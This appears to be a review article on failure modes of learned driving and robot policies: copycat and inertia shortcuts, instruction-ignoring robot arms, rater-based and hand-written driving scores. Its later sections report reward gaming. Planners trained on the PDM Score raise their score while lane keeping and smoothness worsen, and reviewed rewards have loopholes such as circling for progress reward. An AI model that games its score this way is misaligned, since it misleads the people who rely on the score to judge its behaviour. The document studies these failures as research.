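| 1–19 | The road is clear | Drive | Drive | 19 of 19 |
| 20 | A pedestrian steps out | Brake | Drive | 0 of 1 |
| 21–39 | The pedestrian crosses | Brake | Brake | 19 of 19 |
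| 40 | The road clears | Drive | Brake | 0 of 1 |
| 41–59 | The road stays clear | Drive | Drive | 19 of 19 |
| 60 | A traffic light turns red | Brake | Drive | 0 of 1 |

Repeating the last action is right in 57 of 60 frames, or 95%, but wrong in every frame where the driver had to respond to something. A policy that always gives 95% probability to repeating the last action has an average loss of about 0.20. The loss is higher, about 0.33, for a policy that uses only the current image, picks the right action in 90% of frames and always gives its pick 90% probability. The copying policy has the lower loss even though the other policy would brake for the pedestrian nine times in ten, if its mistakes fall evenly.

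When a copycat policy drives the car, the previous action it repeats is its own, not the human driver's. A moving car therefore keeps going and hits the pedestrian, and a stopped car never starts. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) points out that the loss is low on validation data too, so this is not overfitting.

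Wen and colleagues looked for copying in six simulated movement tasks, such as making a humanoid walk. For each task, they trained a small network to predict the next action from the previous nine. In all six tasks, the cloned policies' actions were easier to predict than the expert's. On the humanoid, the squared error was 0.69 for the expert and 0.018 for the clone. Some cloned policies for a simulated cheetah never started moving.

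A driving policy can show the same fault without seeing past frames if it is given the car's current speed. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) call this the inertia problem in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*. In their data from the CARLA driving simulator, a car that is stationary in one frame, such as one at a red light, is almost always stationary in the next. The policy therefore associates low speed with not accelerating, so it stops too often and has difficulty restarting when the light turns green.

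### Early repairs

Removing the misleading input is the simplest fix, but it also removes useful information, such as the speed of the car in front, which a single image doesn't contain.

De Haan and colleagues instead trained one network to act with many different subsets of its inputs hidden. They then ran it with different subsets visible and kept the inputs that were associated with high total reward. In two simple control tasks, the method identified the true causes of the expert's actions within tens of trial runs. In Pong and one other game, it restored the score to the level of a policy that had never received the misleading number. They did not test the method on realistic driving.

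Other fixes change the training objective but not the demonstrations. Codevilla and colleagues made the network predict the car's speed from the image, so it would learn visual signs of when to move. Wen and colleagues trained a second network to recover the previous action from the policy's internal features, and penalised the policy when that network succeeded. They also gave the second network the next action, so the policy could keep information common to both actions. They report significant gains on the six movement tasks. Chuang and colleagues trained the part of the network that handles history to predict only the change in action, which is zero in most frames and large when the driver responds to something. They report better results than earlier methods in CARLA.

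Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues measured both inertia and collisions in *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021). Both matter because a policy that simply presses the accelerator harder will restart more often but also hit more cars. They counted a drive as an inertia failure if the car stayed at almost zero speed for at least 15 seconds before time ran out. Their method selects the few image features whose past values help predict the car's speed, and sets the speed from those alone. In CARLA, it reduced inertia failures by more than 75% and collisions by more than 30% compared with earlier methods.

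### Large driving models still have the problem

These early policies were small, and a model pretrained on web images and text might do better. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned vision-language models on about 50,000 samples of recorded driving. The full version received camera images and text giving the car's current state, past motion and navigation goal, and it wrote out its reasoning before planning. Another version received no images and wrote no reasoning.

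In a simulator where the other traffic replayed its recorded motion, the full version scored 92.38 and the blind version 92.54. Removing the car's past motion and current state lowered the full version's score to 81.32. Also removing the navigation goal, which any planner needs, lowered it by only about two more points, to 79.19. When Song and colleagues reversed the sideways part of the car's past motion, the plan reversed direction too. In every case they inspected, the written reasoning still described the correct manoeuvre.

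A blind planner can do well in a test where little unexpected happens. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested how Alpamayo 1.5, an earlier relative of Alpamayo 2 Super, responds when the car ahead stops unexpectedly. In each of 38 scenes, reconstructed in simulation from recorded drives, the car ahead either continued as recorded or stopped in the lane. Alpamayo never hit the car when it drove on, but hit it in 42.1% of scenes when it stopped. In the 24 scenes where only braking could prevent a collision, Alpamayo slowed by about 2 metres per second compared with the run in which the other car drove on, but still hit the stopped car 13 times.

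Poor vision does not explain this. In a separate simulator, Cercola and colleagues compared scenes containing an obstacle with otherwise identical scenes, and a simple classifier using Alpamayo's internal image features could tell them apart almost perfectly. On 120 ordinary clips, removing the car's past motion changed the planned forward movement roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras. The model's written reasoning had even less effect. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) similarly found that giving Alpamayo 1.5 contradictory reasons to brake, turn or accelerate hardly changed its planned paths.

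Cercola and colleagues also tried a fix that needs no retraining. As the model turns noise into a trajectory, their method pushes the trajectory away from continuing past a safe stopping point. Collisions in the 24 scenes fell from 13 to zero, but they supplied the obstacle's exact position and kept the correction on throughout. A version that estimated the position from the model's own features worked at new sites in one simulator but did not transfer to the simulator with the reconstructed drives, partly because it did not reliably distinguish stopped cars from moving ones.

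Engineers can also redesign the model to process the scene and the car's own motion in separate branches. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) reports that this made the model rely less on the car's motion. The paper's planning scores are open-loop, however, so they don't show whether the car would restart at a green light.

### Manipulation policies that ignore the instruction

For a robot arm, the misleading cue is often the scene. If every demonstration with a certain set of groceries on the table shows the robot picking up the salad dressing, the policy can do the task without using the instruction. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), which modifies a widely used set of simulated tasks called LIBERO, reports that a policy made nearly the same movement when the instruction was a string of random letters. When the dressing was missing, the arm still closed its gripper where the bottle usually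 stood.

*LangForce* (2026) trained a VLA without instructions and tested it on 24 simulated household tasks. The model succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the same model trained with instructions. Because the two scores are so close, a benchmark like this can hardly detect whether a robot follows instructions.

*Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly by leaving the scene unchanged and asking the robot for a different object that was visible and within reach. The experiment used two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two world-action models, which also learn to predict future video. The table gives the share of trials in which the robot clearly went for each object.

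| Setting | Policy | Object now requested | Object from the original task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 94.2% |

The robots usually completed the old task competently, so lack of skill does not explain the failure. In a wrong-object failure, a robot handles an object that the instruction did not name and fails the requested task. Imitation alone produces this failure here, though training on a learned reward can too. Jiang and colleagues could also identify the newly requested object from the policies' internal features, so the instruction had reached the network but did not determine the action.

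Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, found that an instruction can be a misleading cue too. Three of the six VLAs they tested followed the scene, as in Jiang and colleagues' experiments. When given a new request, the other three, including π0.5, mostly went to where the requested object had stood during training, even if it now stood elsewhere. This seems to conflict with the results for π0.5 in the table. One possible explanation is that the original target sometimes stood where the requested object had stood in training, so both shortcuts would lead to the same wrong object.

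In π0.5, the instruction can affect the action directly or through the image, by helping the model locate the named object. Zhang and colleagues blocked each route separately in 200 trials with moved objects. The unmodified policy reached the object 29 times. It never reached the object when the image route was blocked, but reached it 64 times when the direct route was blocked. With the objects in their usual places, the policy still reached them in 199 of 200 cases when the direct route was blocked, so ordinary tests would not have exposed the problem. Strengthening the image route and suppressing the direct one at run time raised task success with moved objects from 16.6% to 40.8%. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) instead uses a training method called task scrubbing, which discourages the policy from using visual cues in place of the instruction.

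### Narrow data or an incomplete objective

Researchers give two explanations for these failures, and the first is the training data. Codevilla and colleagues trace the inertia problem to "a subtle dataset bias". Jiang and colleagues note that many robot datasets repeatedly pair a scene with one task. Cercola and colleagues add that recorded driving rarely shows a moving car closing in on a stationary obstacle, because human drivers avoid that situation. On this view, the imitation loss is sound. A policy that follows instructions and one that ignores them must act differently in some situations, and with enough demonstrations of those situations, the one that ignores instructions would have the higher loss.

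Jiang and colleagues' own results support this. Replacing the instruction with a random sentence lowered π0.5's success rate from 98.2% to 64.9% on a group of LIBERO tasks that can be identified from the objects in the scene. On another group, where all the tasks share one arrangement of objects, the success rate fell from 98.0% to 11.7%. Behaviour cloning did produce a policy that depended on the instruction when the task could not be identified from the scene.

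The opposing view is that a loss ranks policies only once someone computes it on a dataset. On this view, the objective is misspecified if two policies have the same loss on the recordings that engineers used but the user clearly prefers one. Wen and colleagues similarly say that the imitation objective "would encourage" copying. More recordings of ordinary driving would not help, because they would contain the same high proportion of frames in which nothing changes. Codevilla and colleagues found that performance can even get worse with more data, if common behaviour accumulates faster than variety.

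The second view is more convincing for the copycat. In the invented recording, the copycat has a lower loss than the other policy, so the objective favors the worse policy. Wen, Chuang and their colleagues also report gains from changing the objective while keeping the same demonstrations, so the data already contained enough information for a better policy. Song and colleagues failed to repair their model with reinforcement learning, but this is weak evidence against changing the objective. Their reward measured how closely the plan's position and speed matched the recorded drive, and a blind planner could already match those.

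For a true tie, the choice between the two descriptions matters less than what the recordings contain. If even three frames in sixty separate the good policy from the bad one, engineers can give those frames more weight. But if a robot has received only one request in each scene, no reweighting will separate the policy that follows the instruction from the one that ignores it. Someone then has to demonstrate a second request in the same scene or build in a rule that the instruction takes priority.

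## Matching one recorded drive: Waymo's human-rated trajectories

Behaviour cloning treats the recorded drive as the right answer, and engineers often make the same assumption when they test the trained model. Their usual measure is average displacement error (ADE). If a planner proposes waypoints $\hat p_1, \dots, \hat p_T$ and the recorded car was at $p_1, \dots, p_T$ at the same moments, then

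$$\mathrm{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \hat p_t - p_t \rVert,$$

and a lower value is better. As Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, point out, scores of this kind turn planning into an imitation task.

Suppose a traffic cone stands in a wide lane, and the recorded driver passed it on the left with 20 cm to spare. Plan A takes the same route about 0.3 m further to the right and clips the cone, so its ADE is 0.3 m. Plan B passes the cone on the right with plenty of room. It is about 3 m from the recorded path beside the cone and 2 m from it on average, so its ADE is 2 m. The plan that hits the cone therefore scores much better. A cautious plan can score even worse than plan B. If the recorded car drove at a steady 10 metres per second, a plan C that follows the same line but slows by 1 metre per second every second has an ADE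 of about 4.5 m over five seconds.

Averaging over many drivers would not fix this. If half of them pass 1.5 m to the left of the cone's centre and half pass 1.5 m to the right, a waypoint on either line is 1.5 m from the drivers on average. A waypoint on the cone is too, so ADE is the same for all three. Squared error would favour the cone, as it favoured the middle of the bag of chips.

### How Waymo collected its ratings

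The self-driving company Waymo asked people to grade several possible paths for the same moment. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting dataset of 4,021 driving segments, each 20 seconds long, with video from eight cameras, a route command and the car's recent motion. People drove in some recordings and an autonomous system drove in others, so a model that imitates the recordings sometimes copies that system rather than a person.

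The researchers wanted rare scenes. They searched Waymo's logs with hand-written rules and a multimodal language model for events such as cyclists losing control nearby, animals on the road or people in uniform directing traffic. In a sample of 6.4 million miles, the search returned 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. Human reviewers kept about 30% of that, which leaves 0.03% of all driving. (Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, the rules page for a public challenge on the dataset, gives 0.003%, which does not fit this arithmetic.)

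For each segment, a labeller watched the whole video and marked the moment when the critical event became visible and the car had begun to respond. A motion-forecasting model then generated up to 64 possible five-second paths from that moment. Software sorted them by speed, acceleration and lane changes, and picked a varied set, usually of fewer than 12. Trained raters chose three of these, including at least one they considered appropriate.

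Each path started with 10 points. Raters deducted 2 points for a safety or traffic-law violation or a late reaction, and 1 point for needless braking or inefficient driving. If a path had several faults, they could deduct more at their discretion. The best path in every scene scored at least 6, which the researchers treat as the minimum for a safe and feasible path.

Xu, Lin and colleagues do not report how often raters would have ranked the recorded drive below another path. The raters graded paths from a forecasting model, and the recorded path did not have to be among them, so the ratings do not measure how often the recorded drive was wrong. Researchers can still use the ratings to score a plan without comparing it to that drive.

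### From three ratings to one score

The Rater Feedback Score (RFS) compares a model's plan with the three graded paths at two moments, 3 and 5 seconds ahead. Each graded path has a margin around it called the trust region. For a car that starts at 11 metres per second or faster, the margin at 3 seconds is 1 m to either side and 4 m forwards or backwards. At 5 seconds, the margins are 1.8 m and 7.2 m. The margins are smaller at lower starting speeds, down to half these values for a car that is almost stationary.

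To compare the plan with a graded path, divide its sideways deviation by the sideways margin and its deviation along the road by the margin along the road, and call the larger result $m$. If raters gave that path $s$ points, the plan earns

$$s \times 0.1^{\max(m-1,\,0)}.$$

Inside the trust region, $m$ is at most 1 and the plan earns the full $s$. Outside it, the score falls quickly. For example, a fast car's plan might be 0.8 m to the side of a path rated 10 after 3 seconds, and 2.16 m to the side after 5 seconds. At 3 seconds, the plan earns 10 points. At 5 seconds, $m$ is 1.2, so the plan earns $10 \times 0.1^{0.2}$, or about 6.3, which makes the average about 8.2. The overall score cannot fall below 4, so a model that turns right when all three graded paths turn left still gets 4 points.

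The published descriptions differ on which graded path determines a plan's score. Xu, Lin and colleagues score the plan against all three paths and take the highest result. Waymo's challenge rules use only the closest path, as does *NTR* (2026), which trains a driving model on the dataset. Suppose a plan lies inside two trust regions, nearer to a path rated 5 than to one rated 10. It gets 10 points under Xu, Lin and colleagues' method and 5 under the challenge rules.

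RFS fixes half of the problem with the cone. If raters gave 10 points to a path on the right, plan B also gets 10 points, however far it is from the recorded drive. But if they gave the recorded line 8 points because it passed too close to the cone, plan A also gets 8 points even though it hits the cone, because it is 0.3 m from that line, well inside the trust region at any speed. The score also doesn't depend on where the car is at 2 or 4 seconds. The 7.2 m margin along the road is enough to put a car past a stop line and onto the crossing beyond it. Waymo says it made this margin wide because depth estimates from cameras are imprecise.

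### How the two scores rank driving models

Waymo (2025) opened its challenge in March 2025, and research groups have since submitted many kinds of model. Hu and colleagues list ten results on the dataset's test scenes.

| Model | RFS (higher is better) | ADE over 5 seconds, in metres (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RAP-DINO | 8.04 | 2.65 |
| Poutine | 7.99 | 2.74 |
| HMVLM | 7.74 | 3.07 |
| DiffusionDrive | 7.69 | 2.99 |
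| dVLM-AD | 7.63 | 3.02 |
| AutoVLA | 7.56 | 2.96 |
| Swin-Trajectory | 7.54 | 2.81 |
| Waymo baseline | 7.53 | 3.02 |
| LightEMMA | 6.52 | 3.73 |
| OpenEMMA | 5.16 | 12.74 |

The same two models rank highest on both scores, and the same two rank lowest. The other six rank in nearly opposite order on the two scores. HMVLM has the highest RFS of the six and the worst ADE, while Swin-Trajectory has the best ADE and almost the lowest RFS. Those six RFS values differ by only 0.21 points, so their order may not mean much. Xu, Lin and colleagues also found only a mild correlation between the two scores across 19 submissions.

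The challenge measures ADE from the path that raters scored highest, so the disagreement in the table comes from using one good path instead of three graded ones. If a recorded driver did something that raters disliked, ADE measured from that drive could match their judgments even less closely.

Xu, Lin and colleagues argue that the choice of score also matters for training. Poutine and AutoVLA were both trained with reinforcement learning after imitation, but Poutine's reward was RFS and AutoVLA's was ADE. Poutine's RFS is 0.43 points higher. The models also learned from different datasets, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. A difference in pretraining could also contribute. *Poutine* (2025) reports that the car's past motion was withheld during one stage, to discourage the planner from relying on it and ignoring the cameras.

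A higher RFS is also not independent proof of better driving when RFS was the reward. To check the score itself, Xu, Lin and colleagues gave a baseline model training on rare scenes, then more cameras, then several attempts at each plan. Its RFS rose from 7.14 to 7.39, as engineers would expect from a sensible score, but all of these tests were open-loop, so nobody drove the plans.

### A language model in place of the raters

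Human ratings are scarce, and Waymo released them for only 479 scenes. In *VL-DPO*, Xu, Jerfel and colleagues (2026) tried using the vision-language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to supply preferences instead. They started with MotionLM, a motion-forecasting model trained by imitation, which generates 12 paths for each scene. They gave Gemini five front-view images taken one second apart, an overhead drawing of each path with the surrounding traffic, and the car's speed and route. They prompted it to identify the important objects, their likely movements and the risks before choosing one path. They then paired the chosen path with each of the other 11 and used DPO to fine-tune MotionLM on the pairs.

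Before any fine-tuning, the researchers checked Gemini's choices against the human ratings. The chosen paths had an average RFS of 7.30, compared with 7.23 for the paths to which MotionLM gave the highest probability and 7.08 for an average one of the 12. Taking MotionLM's most central path every time needs no language model and scored 7.29, so Gemini's choices were hardly better. The researchers nevertheless take the improvement over the most likely paths as evidence that Gemini is a good substitute for human judgement.

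The fine-tuned models did improve, and the paper's ablation separates the contributions.

| Fine-tuning | RFS | ADE, in metres |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.29 | 3.11 |
| DPO on Gemini's choices | 7.44 | 3.79 |
| Imitation of the raters' top path | 7.84 | 3.08 |
| Imitation plus DPO on human ratings | 8.01 | 2.67 |
| Imitation plus DPO on Gemini's choices | 8.16 | 2.88 |

The full method raised RFS by 0.87 points, or 11.94%. Imitating the raters' favourite path provided 0.55 of those, so most of the improvement came from the human labels that Gemini was supposed to replace. Gemini's choices alone added 0.15 points and made ADE considerably worse.

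Surprisingly, training on Gemini's preferences after imitation raised RFS more than training on human preferences did. Xu, Jerfel and colleagues suggest this is because human ratings are noisy and because Gemini provided up to 11 comparisons per scene, while the ratings provided only three. The larger number of comparisons could explain the result even if each of Gemini's was less reliable. A fairer test would use the same number from both sources. The human comparisons did better on ADE, which here measures distance from the raters' favourite path.

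Gemini also had less information than the raters. It received one frame per second, and its camera images did not show what was beside or behind the car, although the overhead drawings included other road users. The raters could watch what the other road users did next. Because Gemini had to choose one of MotionLM's 12 paths, even a scene in which all 12 were bad would produce a "preferred" path and 11 comparisons in its favour.

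### Expert behaviour in place of a judge

Tian and Goel (2025), in *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models*, also compare a model's output with the recorded drive, but in a different way. Their traffic simulation model takes one second of a real scene and generates the next eight seconds for up to 128 vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. Having people rank these simulations is slow. In a study with five participants, ranking a pair took 0.7 seconds with one road user in the scene and 42.1 seconds with 80. Tian and Goel estimate that one person would need about 633 days to rank the data they used.

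Their method samples 64 simulations of each training scene and describes every road user at every moment by five features: whether it is in a collision, its distance from the edge of the road, its clearance from others, its control effort and its speed. A road user's occupancy measure is the collection of feature values it passes through. The method measures the distance between the simulated and recorded occupancy measures with optimal transport, which RAPL used to compare videos of grasps. It treats the 16 closest simulations as preferred and the 16 farthest as dispreferred, then fine-tunes the model on 16 pairs per scene with a loss similar to DPO's.

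This handles both plans in the cone example if the simulator treats the cone as something a car can hit. Plan B has similar speed, similar effort and no collision, so it is close to the recorded drive even though it passes the cone on the other side. Plan A is far from the recorded drive because a difference in collision status counts ten times as much as a difference in speed.

Tian and Goel measured the model's realism, which is higher when the real scene is more probable given 32 of the model's simulations. Fine-tuning raised it from 0.721 to 0.739. When they ranked the model's samples by ADE instead, realism fell to 0.714, although the model's minimum ADE improved slightly. In a separate test, as they selected groups of simulations with lower and lower ADE, realism rose at first and then levelled off, while Tian and Goel's own distance measure stayed informative for longer. In the table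 of Waymo's challenge results, ADE similarly separates the very poor planners from the rest but does little to rank the decent ones.

The improvement depends on which features the reward uses. Realism was 0.724 with collisions alone, 0.710 with progress alone, and 0.705 with comfort alone. The last two scores are lower than before fine-tuning, so a reward that leaves out collisions can make a traffic model less realistic. However, the realism score uses the same features as the ranking, so it does not measure anything that both leave out, and no person judged the result.

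Learning the features instead is also risky. Tian and Goel trained a classifier to tell recorded traffic from simulated traffic, and it relied mostly on smoothness. It gave a smooth simulation with unhuman-like behaviour a 0.88 probability of being recorded, but gave a more human-like one with zigzag paths only 0.19. The common shortcut of treating every recording as good and every simulation as bad left the traffic model's realism score at 0.720.

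The method assumes that people prefer whatever the recorded road users did, and uses this assumption in place of a judge. This is reasonable for traffic simulation, because a realistic simulation should include impatient drivers. It is less reasonable for a car that carries passengers. If the recorded driver followed the car in front too closely, the method would rank a sample that did the same above one that left a comfortable gap.

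### Who the raters stand in for

Even Waymo's human ratings reflect particular preferences, some of which Waymo wrote into the instructions. Under its scoring rules, a path loses as many points for one safety violation as for a needless brake and an unnecessary lane change combined. If the rules are applied literally, a path whose only fault is a near miss gets 8 points, well above the minimum for a safe path. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that preference labels depend on the instructions to raters and on how the scenario is framed.

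Raters judge from a screen, with the candidate paths drawn into a reconstruction of the scene. They don't feel the car lean, as a passenger would, or wonder whether it has seen them, as a pedestrian might. An example in *VL-DPO* shows how this could matter. A pedestrian crossing illegally has almost reached the other side. The original model waits, while the fine-tuned one drives on, and Xu, Jerfel and colleagues call the new plan more efficient and human-like. The passenger would probably agree, but the pedestrian may have preferred the car that waited. RFS gives each graded path a single number, so it can't record that disagreement.

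The raters also compare each path with what other road users did in the recording, and those road users were responding to the recorded car. Suppose a pedestrian stepped back onto the kerb because that car did not slow down. A path that yields to her would seem to brake for somebody who never crosses, and a rater could deduct a point for needless braking. A closed-loop simulator could let her cross, but Xu, Lin and colleagues chose an open-loop test because simulating realistic camera images takes too much computation.

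Five seconds is also short for judging some decisions. A path that moves into the emptier lane can earn 10 points even if that lane is closed 200 m ahead.

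## Hand-written driving scores: published reward functions and the NAVSIM benchmark

With a hand-written score, engineers decide in advance what good driving consists of, give each part a weight, and have a program grade any plan in simulation. Unlike comparing a plan with a recorded or rated path, this doesn't require a recording or a human judgement for every scene. The weights determine, for instance, how much extra speed makes up for a crash.

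In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) studied such rewards in 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving from 2017 to 2020. They analysed ten of them in detail, usually after asking the original researchers for missing information.

### Eight checks for a reward function

The paper proposes eight checks for finding common errors in a reward.

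| Check | Sign of trouble | Example in driving |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | The reward covers how to drive, not only what results | A penalty for changing lanes discourages moving away from an erratic driver |
| Preference order | The reward ranks two trips differently from nearly everyone | A trip that ends in a crash outscores staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | Driving outscores parking at a crash rate that people would reject | One crash per kilometre is acceptable |
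| Loopholes | A trained policy earns reward through unwanted behaviour | A car drives in circles to collect the reward for progress repeatedly |
| Missing outcomes | The reward leaves out something that people care about | Jerky driving costs nothing |
| Double counting | Two terms measure the same outcome | Penalties for collisions and for repairs both count a dented bumper |
| Trial and error | Designers adjust the reward until the policy behaves well in tests | The weights may suit only one learning algorithm |
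| Incomplete description | A publication omits part of the problem | Readers can't tell when a trip ends |

A reward function that fails the check on shaping, preference order, risk or loopholes has a fault, but failing any of the other checks is only a reason to look more closely.

Thirteen of the 19 rewards clearly included shaping. One research group noticed that shaping had made its racing car drive worse: the car missed the best line because the reward favoured the centre of the track. All eight groups that described their design process had tuned the reward by trial and error. Only one of the ten papers studied in detail fully described its learning problem.

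### The crash rate at which driving and parking tie

To check preference order, Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with a car that drives well for half its route and then crashes. Nine of the ten rewards allowed the comparison, and seven of those ranked the car that crashed higher. The reward published with the CARLA simulator, for example, gave one point per metre of progress and subtracted only 0.00002 for total collision damage. On a 1 km route, the car that crashed scored about 501 points and the parked car scored zero.

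The other two rewards ranked parking above a certain crash, so the next check was how much risk of a crash they tolerated. Let $p$ be the probability that a trip succeeds instead of ending in a crash, and let $G$ be the total reward for each outcome. Driving and parking tie when

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}.$$

One of the two rewards was for crossing an intersection. It subtracted 0.01 for every fifth of a second and 10 for a crash, and added 1 for reaching the other side. A car that stays put for the full 20 seconds gets −1. A successful crossing takes about 4 seconds and earns 0.8, and a crash halfway across earns −10.1. Solving for $p$ gives

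$$p = \frac{-1 + 10.1}{0.8 + 10.1} \approx 0.835.$$

Driving therefore scores higher than parking under this reward unless the car crashes on more than about one crossing in six. A crossing is about 20 m long, so driving and parking score equally at one crash every 0.11 km. This calculation ignores discounting, which makes later rewards count for less. Applying the research group's discount factor of 0.99 at every step raises the distance only to about 0.14 km.

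The second reward, from the LeTS-Drive system, tied at one crash every 1.02 km. (This result follows from the crash return of −2,341.9 given by the reward's formula, not the −515.71 printed in the paper's appendix.) Although this reward is stricter, it still tied at a crash rate 2,000 times the paper's rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. To tie at that driver's crash rate, the intersection reward would need a crash penalty of about 180,000 instead of 10.

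An untrained driving policy may learn never to move if the penalty is huge, which is one argument for a small penalty. Knox and colleagues answer that engineers can start from a better policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves.

These findings concern an earlier generation of systems, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) point out in *When the Score Becomes the Target* that engineers have since increasingly trained driving models on shared benchmark scores. They also compared the same planners before and after training on a score, a kind of evidence missing from the 2021 review, which mostly examined rewards on paper.

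### What the PDM Score rewards

The score in question comes from NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives. A planner proposes a path for the next four seconds, and a simulated car follows it while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The scorer then computes the PDM Score, or PDMS:

$$\mathrm{PDMS} = \mathrm{NC} \times \mathrm{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\mathrm{EP} + 5\,\mathrm{TTC} + 2\,\mathrm{C}}{12}.$$

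Every term lies between 0 and 1, and papers usually multiply the final score by 100. NC (no at-fault collision) is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 0 if it causes any other collision. DAC (drivable-area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the road surface. Because these two terms multiply everything else, a zero in either makes the whole score 0.

EP is ego progress, the distance travelled along the route relative to a rule-based reference planner. If neither plan would advance more than 5 m, any plan that passes the two multiplying terms gets full marks for progress. TTC is time to collision, which checks whether the car would soon hit something if it kept its current speed and direction. C is comfort, which is 1 if acceleration, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and turning stay within fixed limits, and 0 otherwise.

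*FPD-Drive* (2026), which presents a recent planner, lists the human drivers' averages on NAVSIM's standard test scenes, known as navtest. They score 1 for NC, DAC and TTC, 0.875 for progress and 0.999 for comfort, so their PDMS is

$$1 \times 1 \times \frac{5(0.875) + 5(1) + 2(0.999)}{12} = \frac{11.373}{12} \approx 0.948,$$

or 94.8 points. Almost all of the missing 5.2 points are for driving less far than the reference planner would have.

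PDMS passes the check that seven of the nine older rewards failed, because it scores staying parked above crashing. A parked car gets no credit for progress but full marks otherwise, for a total of 7/12, or 58.3 points, while a crash gets zero. The risk check is less reassuring, because driving like the recorded humans would score the same on average as staying parked even with a 38% chance of a zero-scored crash in the next four seconds.

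A smaller trade-off is more relevant to a planner that already drives well. Raising progress from 0.875 to 0.975, with all else equal, adds $5 \times 0.1/12$, or about 0.042, and brings the score to 0.989. If the faster plan has a probability $q$ of a crash that scores zero, the two plans tie when

$$(1-q) \times 0.989 = 0.948, \qquad q \approx 0.042.$$

So a tenth more progress offsets about a 4.2% chance of a collision within four seconds. A car that took that risk every four seconds would crash about every 90 seconds. Few passengers would accept this, and the people outside the car gain nothing from the extra speed.

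This figure is calculated from the formula and is not a measured crash rate. It assumes that the slower plan never crashes, that the other terms stay at the human average, and that training maximises the average score. If every crash were into a static object, which only halves the score, the figure would be 8.4%. The trade-off arises only where driving faster adds risk, so a planner on an empty road can gain the extra progress safely.

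Planners have nevertheless scored higher than the human drivers without matching their safety record. *FPD-Drive* reports 95.5 points overall and 93.1 for progress for the version of its planner trained with additional generated data. That version's average NC is 99.3, so it caused a collision in at least 0.7% of scenes, while the recorded drivers caused none. The comparison is slightly unfair to the planner, because the other road users had reacted to the human driver and could not react to the planner.

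### Training on the score

*Fine-tuning is Not Enough* describes a common way to train on PDMS. For each scene, the planner proposes a group of plans, and the simulator gives each plan a reward $r_i$. The plan's advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)},$$

and training makes plans with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. If two plans score 0.95 and 0.96, their advantages are −1 and +1. If they score 0 and 0.96, because one of them crashes, the advantages are again −1 and +1. The severity of a crash therefore counts only in comparison with the other plans in its group. When every plan in a group gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the scene teaches the planner nothing.

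In *Fine-tuning is Not Enough*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this method to train an add-on that adjusts an existing planner's plans. With DiffusionDrive, a planner trained by imitation, the add-on raised PDMS from 88.1 to 91.2. Progress rose from 82.2 to 88.3, while comfort fell from 100 to 94.1. Under the formula, the gain in progress adds about 2.5 points and the loss of comfort subtracts about 1 point, so the exchange raises the score.

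Training on driving scores does not always favour speed. DriveDPO, a 2025 method, applies a safety-oriented form of DPO. In the results Lian and colleagues list, it raised PDMS from 88.8 to 90.0, but the progress score rose by only 0.3 points. The scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and time to collision improved more.

### The same planners before and after

Zhu and colleagues evaluated released planners on navtest and measured several behaviours that PDMS leaves out. They scored driving direction and lane keeping out of 100. Heading jitter adds up how abruptly the planned direction changes between waypoints. Smoothing displacement is the farthest any waypoint moves when software averages it with its two neighbours, so an uneven path or speed gives a larger value.

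| Planner | PDMS | Driving direction | Lane keeping | Heading jitter, in radians | Smoothing displacement, in metres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, 2B | 86.3 → 90.5 | 98.0 → 96.7 | 86.0 → 80.2 | 0.50 → 1.69 | 0.105 → 0.288 |
| ReCogDrive, 8B | 86.9 → 90.3 | 98.0 → 97.4 | 85.7 → 83.2 | 0.64 → 1.56 | 0.109 → 0.281 |
| Qwen-Drive | 87.9 → 90.5 | 98.7 → 98.5 | 86.3 → 85.1 | 0.48 → 0.55 | 0.116 → 0.212 |
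| DiffusionDrive, versions 1 and 2 | 88.1 → 90.9 | 98.1 → 96.8 | 86.0 → 84.0 | 0.62 → 1.99 | 0.103 → 0.387 |
| NoRD | 73.8 → 84.6 | 94.6 → 96.3 | 81.3 → 82.7 | 0.99 → 0.78 | 0.157 → 0.126 |

In each cell, the value after the arrow is for the version trained with reinforcement learning. Every planner's PDMS rose, but four of the five kept to their lanes less well and planned less smooth movements. Qwen-Drive's small change in driving direction could be due to chance. The two DiffusionDrive versions are separate releases, so reinforcement learning may not explain all the differences between them.

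NoRD improved on every measure in the table. It started with a much lower score, so it had more room to raise its score by driving better. It also chooses from a fixed set of paths derived from human driving, which may have kept it from finding strange ones. Qwen-Drive's reward included a term for staying close to the recorded drive, and its driving direction hardly changed.

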